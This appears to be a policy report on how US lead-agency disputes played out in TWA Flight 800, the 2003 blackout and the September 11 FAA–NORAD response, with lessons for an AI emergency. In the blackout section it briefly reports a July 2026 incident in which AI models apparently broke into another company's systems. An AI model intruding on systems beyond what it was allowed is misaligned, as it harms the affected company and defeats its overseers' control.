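# Lead-agency disputes in past US crises and what they imply for an AI emergency

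## What a lead agency is and how the United States chooses one

In the United States, a lead agency is the agency that directs or coordinates the response to an incident while other agencies support it. Most large emergencies involve more than one agency. In 2001, more than 40 federal departments and agencies had some role in combating terrorism, according to *Bioterrorism* (2001), testimony to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. Naming a lead agency settles who sets priorities and who speaks to the public.

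The term "lead agency" covers only the federal part of a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2018) says that a mayor or other local official leads for the community, the governor for the state and the President for the federal government. Federal agencies support the states rather than take command of them.

Several times since the 1990s, officials have had to work out who was in charge while an emergency was already under way, and in some of those emergencies people died or went unprotected in the meantime. An emergency that starts with an AI system could raise the same problem, since it might disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at once, which each deal with a different federal department. This report assesses which of the old patterns such an incident would repeat, which it would escape, and how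 strong the evidence is. The cases are all American, from the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 to the COVID-19 pandemic. In the United States, states hold their own emergency powers and federal agencies act under separate statutes, so the lessons may apply less well to more centralised governments.

### The main agencies

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates federal crimes, including terrorism, and gathers intelligence inside the country. After an attack, its agents need the scene preserved as evidence.
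- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, tracks outbreaks, runs laboratories and advises state health departments. In 2001 it also held the national stockpile of emergency medicines, meant to reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send it.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) dates from 1979 and coordinates federal disaster aid. In the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the comparison is with a concierge for the government's resources.
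- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and absorbed FEMA along with border and transport security agencies. Its Secretary coordinates the federal response to major domestic incidents.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, helps governments and companies protect their computer systems and restore them after an attack. Most of its work with private companies is voluntary.
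- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also in DHS, screens airline passengers. It oversees the security of pipelines and railways too, and can issue binding orders to their operators.
- The Department of Energy (DOE) works with fuel and power companies to keep energy flowing in an emergency. It also supplies scientists and equipment when an incident involves nuclear material.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, runs air traffic control and regulates the safety of civil aviation.
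- The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint military command of the United States and Canada. It watches for threats in the air and can send fighter aircraft to meet them.

### Authority, command and coordination

Having "the lead" can mean having legal authority, operational command or responsibility for coordination, and an agency can have any of these without the others.

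An agency's legal authority is its power under the law to act or spend money. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) lists three grounds on which a federal agency may direct work at the scene. A statute may give it the job. The incident may be on federal property, as when the Forest Service fights a fire in a national forest. Or a local government may hand over part of its authority, as Colorado jurisdictions did during the 2013 floods, when federal teams took on search and rescue.

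Operational command is the power to direct particular people and equipment, and agencies seldom transfer it to one another. The *United States Government Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), signed by six departments and agencies, left each in operational control of whatever it sent to the scene. Troops helping civilian authorities likewise stay under the Secretary of Defense.

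A lead agency mostly coordinates other agencies. Under the 2023 FEMA plan, the lead appoints a senior official, decides which agencies need to take part, develops objectives, looks for gaps and acts as principal spokesperson, while the others keep using their own powers. The 2001 terrorism plan defined "coordinate" even more modestly, as to "advance systematically an exchange of information among principals" who might need it. An agency can therefore lead without being able to make another agency do anything. If persuasion fails, the disagreement has to go to the cabinet or the President.

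At the scene, responders organise themselves through the incident command system, a standard structure that firefighters, police and federal teams all use. When an incident falls within one jurisdiction and one agency's remit, a single incident commander sets the objectives. When no single agency has the authority or resources to manage alone, those with legal authority or functional responsibility may form a unified command. They agree on common objectives and a single plan, and each keeps command of its own people. At a higher level, senior officials may also form a unified coordination group to share information and arrange resources, but they cannot direct anyone outside their own chain of command. Unified command lets agencies work together without first deciding which of them is in charge, but it depends on their agreeing about what to do.

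### Four ways to name a lead

Congress can name a lead agency by statute. It has done so for oil and chemical spills, where the Coast Guard directs the response on the coast and the Environmental Protection Agency directs it inland. Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, FEMA takes the lead only when the President declares an emergency or major disaster. Much then depends on how the law defines those terms. The 1974 version covered any "other catastrophe" that needed federal help, and President Carter used it for chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift of 1980. Both uses were controversial, according to the Congressional Research Service. Incidents outside the act's present definitions often get no declaration, and FEMA helps with those only if another authority brings it in.

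A president can also assign the lead by directive, a written order to the executive branch. In 1995, Presidential Decision Directive 39 (PDD-39), *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism*, which has since been partly declassified, gave the State Department the lead for terrorist incidents abroad. In 2016, another White House directive named lead agencies for significant cyber incidents. A directive is quicker to produce than a statute, but it cannot override one, and the next president can withdraw it.

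Standing plans add more detail. The 1992 Federal Response Plan assigned a primary agency to each kind of disaster support, with Health and Human Services responsible for medical care. Such a plan works only if the agencies know their roles. Transportation Department officials told GAO that their department was supposed to deliver supplies for FEMA and learned what this involved during a May 2000 exercise that simulated a biological attack on Denver.

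The remaining method is to appoint a lead during the crisis. Under the FEMA plan, the President may designate a single lead in novel, complex or very large incidents, where authorities may overlap or be uncertain. In 2005 the Homeland Security Secretary, Michael Chertoff, named a principal federal official for Hurricane Katrina the day after landfall. The post carried no power to direct other federal officials, as a House select committee noted in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). An unfamiliar kind of emergency is likely to depend on this method, since lawmakers and planners mostly write for hazards they have already seen.

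### The 1995 division: crisis and consequence

President Clinton signed PDD-39 in June 1995. Parts of it were secret, but the National Security Council released a summary, which appeared in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996). FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997) later set out the practical rules.

The scheme divided the response to terrorism into two jobs. The FBI was in charge of crisis management, which meant preventing or ending the attack and investigating it, through intelligence, surveillance, negotiation, tactical operations and forensics. FEMA was in charge of consequence management, which meant protecting public health and safety, restoring essential services and bringing relief to victims. This division followed American law, which gives the federal government primary authority to respond to terrorism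 and the states primary authority to respond to its consequences.

Under the 2001 terrorism plan, a "lead agency" headed one function and the "lead federal agency" headed the entire federal response. The FBI and FEMA were both lead agencies, and the FBI was also the lead federal agency until the Attorney General transferred that role to FEMA. Before doing so, the Attorney General had to consult the directors of both agencies and determine that the law enforcement goals had been met, no immediate threat remained and federal crisis management was no longer necessary.

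The division between crisis and consequence management was clearer in the plan than it would be in an attack. Public health and safety appeared in both definitions, since the 2001 plan also put its "assurance" under crisis management. Once a weapon of mass destruction had gone off, consequence management would generally take priority, but the FBI would remain the overall lead until the Attorney General acted, which might take weeks if the attacker was still at large. The planners anticipated some of these problems, warning that a biological attack might have no defined site and that different authorities might control overlapping perimeters.

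PDD-39 treated hijackings separately. It gave the FAA exclusive responsibility for coordinating any law enforcement activity that affected the safety of people aboard a hijacked aircraft, and in the same paragraph made the FBI responsible for procedures to resolve terrorist hijackings.

Clinton's *Presidential Decision Directive-62* (1998) kept the division between the FBI and FEMA. By autumn 2001, officials from several agencies were telling GAO that the coordinating roles of the Justice Department, the FBI, FEMA and the White House budget office were not always clear and sometimes overlapped.

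### The 2003 directive: one principal official

President George W. Bush ended the formal division in February 2003. Under the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), the government treats crisis and consequence management as "a single, integrated function", and the Secretary of Homeland Security is the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The Secretary coordinates federal resources if any one of four conditions holds:

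- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, asks for the Secretary's help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have requested federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President tells the Secretary to take charge.

The third condition would cover almost any incident in which two agencies could dispute the lead. HSPD-5 also required a common national system for managing incidents, based on incident command and unified command. It also called for a single National Response Plan to replace the separate federal plans.

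The merger was narrower than its wording suggests. The Attorney General, generally acting through the FBI, kept the lead in criminal investigations of terrorism. The Secretary of Defense kept command of the troops, and the Secretary of State kept international coordination. Bush directed every agency to cooperate with all four cabinet members in their "individual leadership responsibilities", but he did not change any agency's legal authority. The Homeland Security Secretary therefore gained a broad duty to coordinate but no new power to command other departments.

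HSPD-5, as amended, was still in use when FEMA published its 2023 plan. So was Presidential Policy Directive 44 of November 2016, which provides for lead agencies in particular types of incident and sets out their duties. Both may change, because President Trump ordered a review of such policies in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* describes the aim as moving decisions to state and local governments. FEMA's future was also undecided in mid-2026, and members of Congress had introduced bills that ranged from making it a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

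### How the lead comes into dispute

A lead-agency dispute can take four forms, and one crisis may show several of them.

Two agencies may each have a good legal claim to the lead, because the same place can be both a crime scene and a disaster scene. Investigators want to preserve evidence there, while rescuers or health officials want to get people out or clean up.

Sometimes no agency takes the lead, because each assumes the job is another's or because the event resembles nothing in the plans. This is harder to spot from outside than an open dispute, since every agency may be busy with its own part of the work.

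Sometimes the lead passes late from one agency to another, and this risk is greatest when the choice of lead depends on a fact nobody knows yet, such as whether an explosion was deliberate. Under the FEMA plan, agencies are to treat a suspected act of terrorism as a real one until the Attorney General determines otherwise. The plan does not specify how long they should wait before changing course.

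Finally, officials may bypass the named lead, which keeps its title while the White House, another department or people in the field make the decisions. HSPD-5 gives White House assistants no authority to issue orders to agencies, but a president can still work through someone other than the designated lead.

The evidence that any of this happened is stronger when someone can show that a decision came late, or never came, because officials did not know or did not accept whose decision it was. A slow or poor response is not enough, because agencies also fail when they lack information, supplies or staff, and a clear lead would not have fixed those shortages.

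## Attack or accident: TWA Flight 800 and the 2003 blackout

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates why aircraft, trains and ships crash. The FBI investigates when a crash may have been deliberate. When an airliner crashes for no clear reason, it can take months to learn whether it was an accident or an attack, but one of the two agencies has to control the wreckage from the first day.

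TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's for 16 months before concluding, in November 1997, that it had no evidence of a crime. The NTSB issued its final report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), almost three years later. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's (2001) summary of the findings, a mixture of fuel vapour and air exploded in the centre wing tank, probably because a short circuit outside the tank sent voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

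### Two agencies with a claim

Under the law in force in 1996, an NTSB accident investigation had priority over any other federal agency's, with no exception for suspected crimes. Congress did not add that exception until 2000, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The same law still let other agencies investigate under their own statutes, and the FBI had several, including those on terrorism and the destruction of aircraft.

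In practice the FBI led. Most of the public evidence about how it led comes from a May 1999 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000). The hearing was not neutral. Its chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, opened by calling the FBI's leadership a disaster, and three of the four panels consisted of witnesses he had called to describe what went wrong. But two FBI officials answered them, and GAO later investigated one of the most serious charges.

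The FBI had good reasons to suspect an attack. The crew had sent no distress call. Within a day, witnesses were describing flare-like objects in the sky, and missile analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency thought many of the descriptions very consistent with a shoulder-launched missile. In New York, Ramzi Yousef was on trial for a plot to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific. Lewis Schiliro, who directed the FBI's work at the local Coast Guard station that night, told the senators his colleagues feared that if somebody had fired a missile, the attacker was still at large under the flight path of one of the world's busiest airports.

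The FBI was also far larger. Henry Hughes, a senior NTSB investigator, estimated that the hangar where the agencies laid out the wreckage held about 100 FBI agents and others for each NTSB investigator. He also blamed his own agency. Robert Francis, the NTSB board member in charge, never came to the daily progress meetings and, in Hughes's view, gave the agency's authority away. The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, offered GAO a similar explanation for its report *FBI* (1999), citing the strong personality of James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, and the weak personalities of the NTSB officials at the scene.

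### Photographs, wreckage and witnesses

The FBI treated the hangar as a possible crime scene. It banned all cameras but its own, and when it relaxed that rule, it still insisted on developing the film. Michael Marx, head of the NTSB's materials laboratory, never received the photographs that an FBI photographer took for him in October 1996. His colleague Frank Zakar handed in several rolls of film during the first weeks and never saw them again. Schiliro said the FBI kept negatives in case a court needed them, but he agreed that Zakar should have had prints. After the hearing, the FBI searched its files for the negatives but had not found them by the time it sent its written reply.

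NTSB investigators also struggled to learn which pieces had left the building. For months, Hughes and others asked without success for a log of evidence going to laboratories. When Zakar asked what the FBI had sent to Washington, agents told him they could not give him a list but would read the items out while he wrote them down. Hughes also described careless handling. Victims' clothing went mouldy after a refrigerated truck ran out of fuel, and he saw an agent trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer. Schiliro did not dispute that people had made mistakes, but pointed out that the recovery had brought in more than a million pieces.

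The laboratory results caused a quarrel within the FBI. Its chemists found traces of high explosive on three occasions. William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist, examined the metal around the traces and saw none of the damage a bomb would leave. By his account, he told Kallstrom that the FBI had a cardboard box with residue inside and sides that did not even bulge. Kallstrom insisted it was a bomb. Tobin believed that a public announcement was imminent and warned that he would not support it.

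The FBI was more careful in its actual announcements, on August 23 and 30. It said examiners had found explosive traces of unknown origin and could not conclude that a bomb had brought the aircraft down. Donald Kerr, who took over the FBI laboratory the following year, cited these announcements as evidence that managers had listened to their scientists. In September the FAA reported that police had used the same aircraft in June to train dogs to find explosives, which offered an innocent explanation for the traces.

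Tobin testified that by then the metallurgists and bomb technicians in both agencies agreed that the wreckage showed no bomb or missile damage. The FBI's field managers wanted more tests and brought in Brookhaven National Laboratory to examine small holes in the fuselage, although Marx considered its staff unqualified to judge wreckage. Tobin refused an order to cut 1,000 random samples from the aircraft, partly because he thought examining it was the NTSB's job. Schiliro answered that nobody in government had data on what a missile does to a 747, and that the FBI would have deserved harsh criticism if it had missed a sophisticated attack.

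The NTSB depended on the FBI for eyewitness evidence. Schiliro said the FBI had offered, on the morning after the crash, to let NTSB staff take part in all its interviews. But the NTSB's witness group based its later study on the FBI's interview documents. The missile analysts had attended some of those interviews, which may have affected the questions.

### The report that did not arrive

The dispute involving a third agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), came closest to endangering the public. The ATF, then part of the Treasury, investigates fires and explosions. In January 1997 its specialists concluded that the fuel tank had exploded and that a fuel gauge probe had probably ignited the fuel, though they could not find the source of the electricity. Andrew Vita, the ATF official who had ordered the report, feared that about 100 similar aircraft might have the same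 fault.

When ATF tried to deliver the report on March 13, Kallstrom first refused it and then took it reluctantly. He asked Raymond Kelly, a Treasury under secretary and longtime friend, to make sure it went only to the FBI. Kelly agreed. He told GAO he had expected the FBI to forward it.

The FBI said that it had, and produced an unsigned covering letter to the NTSB. GAO found no record that the NTSB had received anything, and determined that the letter in the FBI's file was an original ready for signature. An FBI official conceded that somebody might have filed it by mistake. Kallstrom and Schiliro both told GAO that the FBI had decided what information the NTSB would receive and when. By GAO's account, the FBI had also withheld a CIA report that ruled out a missile.

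The FBI distrusted the NTSB's "party system", under which airlines and manufacturers join the investigation. It had some grounds, because it was also checking whether anyone had deliberately broken maintenance or certification rules, and employees of the companies in the hangar could have turned out to be suspects.

There is strong evidence that the dispute caused friction and wasted effort, but much weaker evidence that it delayed a safety measure. The NTSB received an unofficial copy of the ATF report but could not cite it publicly when pressing the FAA to act faster on 747 fuel tanks. Vita was satisfied, though, that NTSB investigators already knew the theory because they had helped to develop it. The NTSB had made recommendations about the tanks in December 1996, eleven months before the FBI closed its case. The FBI was also not alone in keeping the question open, since in June 1997 the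 NTSB was still considering a missile or a small bomb among six possible causes.

The FBI also did work that the NTSB could not have managed alone. Its agents guarded the hangar around the clock and staffed trawlers that raked the sea floor for six months after the divers stopped. They pressed for a 92-foot reconstruction of the fuselage over the objections of NTSB managers. The combined effort recovered about 96% of the aircraft.

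Tobin, one of the FBI's sharpest critics, said he had worked happily with the NTSB for 25 years and this case was an aberration. The FBI had usually sent one or two metallurgists, who could call for more agents if the wreckage looked suspicious. That arrangement seems to have depended on the FBI having no strong suspicion at the start.

### The rule of 2000

Congress rewrote the priority rule in November 2000. Under section 1131 of the U.S. Code's transport title, a suspicion of crime can now have two different effects.

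- Any federal law enforcement agency may notify the NTSB that it suspects an intentional criminal act. The NTSB must then work with that agency to preserve the evidence, but it keeps the lead.
- The Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chairman, may determine that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such an act may have caused the accident. Once notified, the NTSB must give up investigative priority to the FBI.

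After a handover the NTSB may continue its own investigation, and it alone decides the probable cause. The two agencies must share relevant information promptly. Under the NTSB's regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, the NTSB has the first right to reach wreckage and interview witnesses, and it alone decides when and how to test evidence. Those rules would have settled many of the arguments in the hangar, but they make an exception for suspected crimes.

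The new rule probably would not have kept the FBI from leading on TWA 800. It requires only a reasonable possibility of a crime, and the missing distress call and the witness reports would probably have met that threshold in July 1996. The main difference is that the Attorney General would have had to make the decision openly, after hearing from the NTSB.

The statute also sets no date for reviewing the Attorney General's determination and no procedure for returning the lead to the NTSB when suspicion of a crime fades. In the TWA 800 investigation, that suspicion had arguably faded by September 1996, 14 months before the FBI withdrew. The duty to share information was already law in 1996, when the FBI was deciding what the NTSB could see.

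Congress also ordered the agencies to revise their 1977 agreement on investigating accidents. By August 2005 they were running joint training at the NTSB's centre in Virginia, including a session on how to tell accidents from crimes.

The next major test of the division of labour came within a year of the act, with the hijackings of September 11, 2001. The FBI led the investigation of the four crashes, while the NTSB gave technical help and issued no accident reports. Nobody doubted the cause, so the choice of lead agency was easy. Two months later, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Queens, New York, and many people feared another attack. The NTSB led that investigation and traced the crash to the co-pilot's use of the rudder. Neither case involved months of serious but mistaken suspicion of a crime, which had made TWA 800 so difficult.

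### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, about 50 million people lost power across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The September 11 attacks had happened less than two years earlier, and a computer worm called Blaster had been spreading across the internet for three days. Many people first suspected an attack. President Bush said that evening that it was not terrorism, long before engineers could explain the blackout.

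He and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, set up a joint task force the next day, under the American energy secretary and the Canadian natural resources minister. It had separate working groups for the electric system, the nuclear power plants and security, and the engineers did not have to wait for the security group to finish. That group, led by officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Canadian government, drew on intelligence and law enforcement sources to determine whether a malicious cyber event had caused the blackout or contributed to it.

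The task force's final report, from April 2004, traced the blackout to northern Ohio. Alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company, shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the operators did not realise they had stopped receiving warnings. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed enough. If operators had understood the situation, they could have cut off power to some customers around Cleveland to save the rest of the network. Nobody did, and soon after 4:05 p.m. the failure spread across the region within minutes.

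The security group found no evidence that anyone had caused the blackout deliberately. It judged claims of responsibility in the name of al-Qaeda to be inconsistent with its findings, and it found no sign that worms had significantly affected the power companies' systems. It also helped explain the blackout as an accident by identifying the software failure as a likely contributor and finding no link between that failure and malicious activity.

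### Handing over or working in parallel

The rule of 2000 makes leadership sequential. The safety agency leads until the Attorney General declares a suspected crime, and then the FBI does. Everyone can therefore tell who has the final say over evidence. But the Attorney General has to decide early, when the least is known, and a mistake either way is serious. If the FBI takes over the investigation of an accident, a safety fault may go uncorrected while agents look for a culprit. If the safety agency keeps the lead on a crime, evidence may be lost and the attacker may strike again.

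The blackout task force investigated both explanations in parallel from the start and chose between them based on the evidence, so nobody had to guess the cause in order to choose a lead agency. Parallel investigations require more people and duplicate some of their work. They can also break down, as the NTSB and FBI investigations of TWA 800 did.

The blackout inquiry went better partly because its working groups answered to the same two ministers, who could settle a disagreement, whereas the NTSB is independent and the FBI belongs to the Justice Department. It also helped that much of the evidence consisted of computer logs and recordings, which both groups could study at once, while only one laboratory at a time could test a piece of fuselage. But no strong lead pointed to an attacker in 2003, and a security group with a real suspect might have become as secretive as the FBI was on Long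 Island.

Parallel investigations would suit a computer intrusion because digital evidence is easy to copy. They would have suited the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and the cause was at first uncertain. But logs can contain trade secrets or intelligence, which investigators may refuse to share. A parallel inquiry therefore needs someone above both teams who can order them to share evidence.

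## September 11, 2001: the FAA, NORAD and the order to shoot

On September 11, 2001, the FAA and NORAD had less than two hours to respond, from the first hijacking at about 8:14 a.m. to the crash of the fourth airliner at 10:03, whereas the agencies investigating TWA 800 had months to argue over the evidence. The 9/11 Commission's final report, published in July 2004, gives the fullest account of how the FAA and NORAD worked together. The Commission's staff used radar data, logs and tape recordings, so the report's timings are much more reliable than those the agencies first gave.

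### The hijacking protocol

On paper, the FAA had the lead, as PDD-39 had provided in 1995. Jones (2011), in *The First 109 Minutes*, a US Air Force history, describes the orders on hijacking that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the FAA had issued that summer. The military helped if the FAA asked, and a request for fighters would take this route:

1. The pilot would alert an air traffic controller, by radio or by setting the aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity and altitude, to a special code.
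2. The controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
3. The FAA's hijack coordinator would ask the National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, for an escort.
4. The command center would seek approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
5. NORAD's commanders would pass the order down to a fighter base.

The fighters were then to follow five miles behind the airliner, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue if it crashed. The protocol did not provide for shooting it down, which would need an order from the president and the secretary of defense (the "National Command Authority").

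The Commission found that these rules assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time for messages to go up one chain of command and down the other, and that the hijackers would not be planning to crash.

Past experience seemed to support all three. The previous case to involve both agencies was in 1993, when a man with a starter's pistol forced a Lufthansa airliner to fly to New York and surrendered after landing. The pilot stayed at the controls throughout. Colonel Robert Marr, who worked on the response, said that even then it took more than six hours to get the first fighters behind the aircraft.

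### What the FAA knew and when it told the military

By 2001 Marr commanded NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector, where all four hijackings took place. He had four fighters on alert, two at Otis in Massachusetts and two at Langley in Virginia. The Commission's timeline shows that his staff received little warning.

| Aircraft | FAA suspects a hijacking | FAA tells the Northeast sector | Crash | Warning |
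|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center | Nearly 9 minutes |
| United 175 | About 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center | None |
| American 77 | By 9:21 | 9:34, as missing but not as hijacked | 9:37, Pentagon | None of a hijacking |
| United 93 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

The military had nine minutes' warning about American 11 because managers at the FAA's Boston centre ignored the protocol and contacted it themselves. FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking at 8:32 but did not call the Pentagon. Marr's superior, Major General Larry Arnold, recalled telling him to launch the Otis fighters and "we'll get authorities later". The fighters took off at 8:53, after American 11 had crashed. The hijackers had switched off the airliner's transponder, and nobody had been able to give the fighter pilots a destination.

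When a New York manager tried to report the second hijacking, regional managers were discussing the first and refused to be disturbed. Indianapolis controllers who knew nothing of events in New York lost American 77 from radar at 8:56 and assumed it had crashed. They asked the Air Force to look for wreckage while the airliner flew east towards Washington, undetected for 36 minutes. The Northeast sector learned that American 77 was missing only because its staff had phoned the FAA about another aircraft.

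That other aircraft was American 11. At 9:21, more than half an hour after it had crashed, the Boston centre passed on a mistaken report that it was still flying toward Washington. The Commission never found the source of the error. The Langley fighters took off at 9:30 to meet American 11, but they headed east over the ocean because of an incomplete order and a standard flight plan. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

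United 93 is the clearest case of nobody deciding whether to request fighters. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested them and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command centre in Herndon, Virginia, replied that people well above them had to decide and were working on it. Thirteen minutes later Herndon raised the question with headquarters, where an official answered that "everybody just left the room", and headquarters never made the request.

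Herndon's managers were decisive about civilian traffic, which was the FAA's daily business. They halted take-offs nationwide at 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. After the Pentagon was struck, their operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so safely. But a request for fighters had to go through another department, and the protocol reserved that step for headquarters.

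### Three conference calls

Three separate conference calls began within ten minutes of one another, and any of them could have relayed the FAA's information to the people directing the fighters.

The FAA's conference call began at about 9:20. The Pentagon officer on the line had other work and heard little of use, so listened only from time to time. The White House started a video conference at 9:25, which senior FAA officials joined, but nobody managing the military response took part for the first hour. The Pentagon's call began at 9:29. Equipment problems and trouble finding secure phone numbers kept the FAA off it until 10:17, and the official who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

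At a 9/11 Commission hearing in June 2004, commissioner John Lehman asked who had been in charge on the morning of the attacks, and said the Commission had been unable to find out. General Richard Myers, who was then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that command and control had been in place. But the military chain of command did not include the FAA, which had most of the information.

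A Cold War procedure allowed NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, to take control of the airspace from the FAA. He testified that he held back because four to five thousand aircraft were in the air and NORAD could not keep them apart. The procedure also involved turning off the navigation aids that airliners needed to land. At around 11:00 he used a modified version that left the FAA directing traffic. Giving NORAD the lead earlier would probably have made the skies more dangerous.

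### The order to shoot

An order to fire would normally go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the military commander. President Bush was in Florida and then aboard Air Force One, with a poor telephone connection to the White House. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had gone outside to help the wounded at the Pentagon and did not reach its command center until shortly before 10:30. The decision therefore fell to Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in a shelter under the White House. Graff (2019) points out in *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners* that a vice president is not in the military chain of command.

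Cheney said he phoned Bush soon after entering the shelter's conference room at about 9:58, and that Bush agreed pilots could fire on an airliner that refused to turn away. Bush remembered the conversation, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled hearing Cheney's side of it. The Commission found no written record of the call, although people near Cheney were taking notes. Graff concludes that Cheney probably acted alone. Bush certainly approved the order afterwards.

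The authority then moved as follows:

- **10:02:** The Secret Service began reporting an aircraft heading for Washington. It was United 93, which crashed a minute later. The agents did not realise this, apparently because the FAA display showed a projected path.
- **10:10 to 10:18:** A military aide told Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles away, and later 60 miles. Each time he asked for permission to engage it, and Cheney agreed.
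- **10:14 to 10:19:** An officer at the White House told the Pentagon several times that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they verified that it was hijacked.
- **10:18:** Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had suggested checking with the president. Cheney called Bush, who confirmed the order.
- **10:31:** Arnold's staff sent the authority to the Northeast sector in a chat message.

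The order did not reach the pilots. Marr told the Commission that he did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure what the pilots would, or should, do with it. The Langley pilots, who had reached Washington at about 10:00, had instructions only to identify aircraft. Yet at 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that pilots had the order, and said he understood they had already shot down "a couple of aircraft".

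Marr's superiors defended him at the hearing. Eberhart said that commanders worried as much about shooting down the wrong airliner as about missing a hijacked one. Arnold said that they trained to give permission to fire only when it was needed, and that no fighter was yet pursuing a particular target. Timothy Roemer, another commissioner, suggested that the later pilots heard of such an unusual order, the more likely mistakes became.

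The commanders had good reason to be careful. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked aircraft five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to shoot it down, but it turned out to be a medical helicopter. However, the officers' explanations suggest that they held the order back more out of confusion than as a deliberate safeguard.

Meanwhile, other pilots received much more permissive instructions. General David Wherley, who commanded a National Guard fighter wing at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters and contacted the agency. An agent with a phone at each ear relayed instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Wherley told his pilots to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot.

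The first Andrews fighter took off at 10:38. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about these flights, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew either. Two groups of fighters were soon circling the capital under different rules. The Langley aircraft were fully armed but had no permission to fire. According to *9-11: Rules of Engagement*, a blog post by former Commission staff member Miles Kara, the first Andrews pilots with "weapons free" authority had only guns. A fully armed pair followed after 11:00.

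### Would clearer authority have changed the outcome?

Eberhart testified that fighters could have shot down the hijacked airliners if the FAA had reported each hijacking as soon as it knew, but the question he was answering assumed perfect communication of both information and orders. Before the first two crashes, hardly anyone imagined that the hijackers intended to fly into buildings, so even a commander with full authority would have had little reason to fire. American 77 was a different case because controllers did not find it until 9:32, less than six minutes before it hit the Pentagon.

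United 93 is the best test of whether the military could have stopped an airliner. The Commission estimated that it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not fought back. The Northeast sector heard of the hijacking at 10:07, so it would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the airliner, obtain permission to shoot and get the pilots to act. Permission arrived at 10:31, after the airliner would have reached Washington. Nobody had told the Langley pilots about hijacked airliners, and their leader suspected a Russian missile attack. Arnold said he would have ordered them to fire under emergency powers if necessary, but the Commission thought NORAD's commanders were unlikely to have done so without authorisation.

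So authority to shoot would have come too late, but late information was the larger problem. If the FAA had called the military when Cleveland first asked, at 9:36, the sector would have had at least 37 minutes' warning. Cheney's order took roughly 15 to 20 minutes to reach the sector, which might still have been fast enough if the sector's officers had then passed it on. The delay caused no deaths because United 93 had already crashed.

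Unclear responsibility may have done more harm in the simpler task of warning pilots. At 9:07 the Boston centre asked Herndon to tell aircraft to increase cockpit security. The Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so, and several FAA officials later said that such warnings were the airlines' job. American Airlines sent none. At United, dispatcher Ed Ballinger began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at 9:24, the captain asked him to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28. A prompt response to Boston's request could have given the crew about 20 minutes to prepare, though nobody can know whether they would have kept the hijackers out.

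### Corrected accounts and later changes

For almost three years, official accounts made the response look better than it had been. PBS (2001) reported that within days of the attacks, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said the Air Force had been tracking United 93 and could have brought it down. In May 2003, NORAD officials told the Commission that the FAA had reported United 93 as hijacked at 9:16 and American 77 at 9:24. Those times would have given the military 47 and 14 minutes to respond. But United 93 had not yet been hijacked at 9:16, and the 9:24 report was actually the false one that American 11 was still flying. No public statement by the FAA or the Defense Department had mentioned that fighters took off to chase American 11 after it had crashed.

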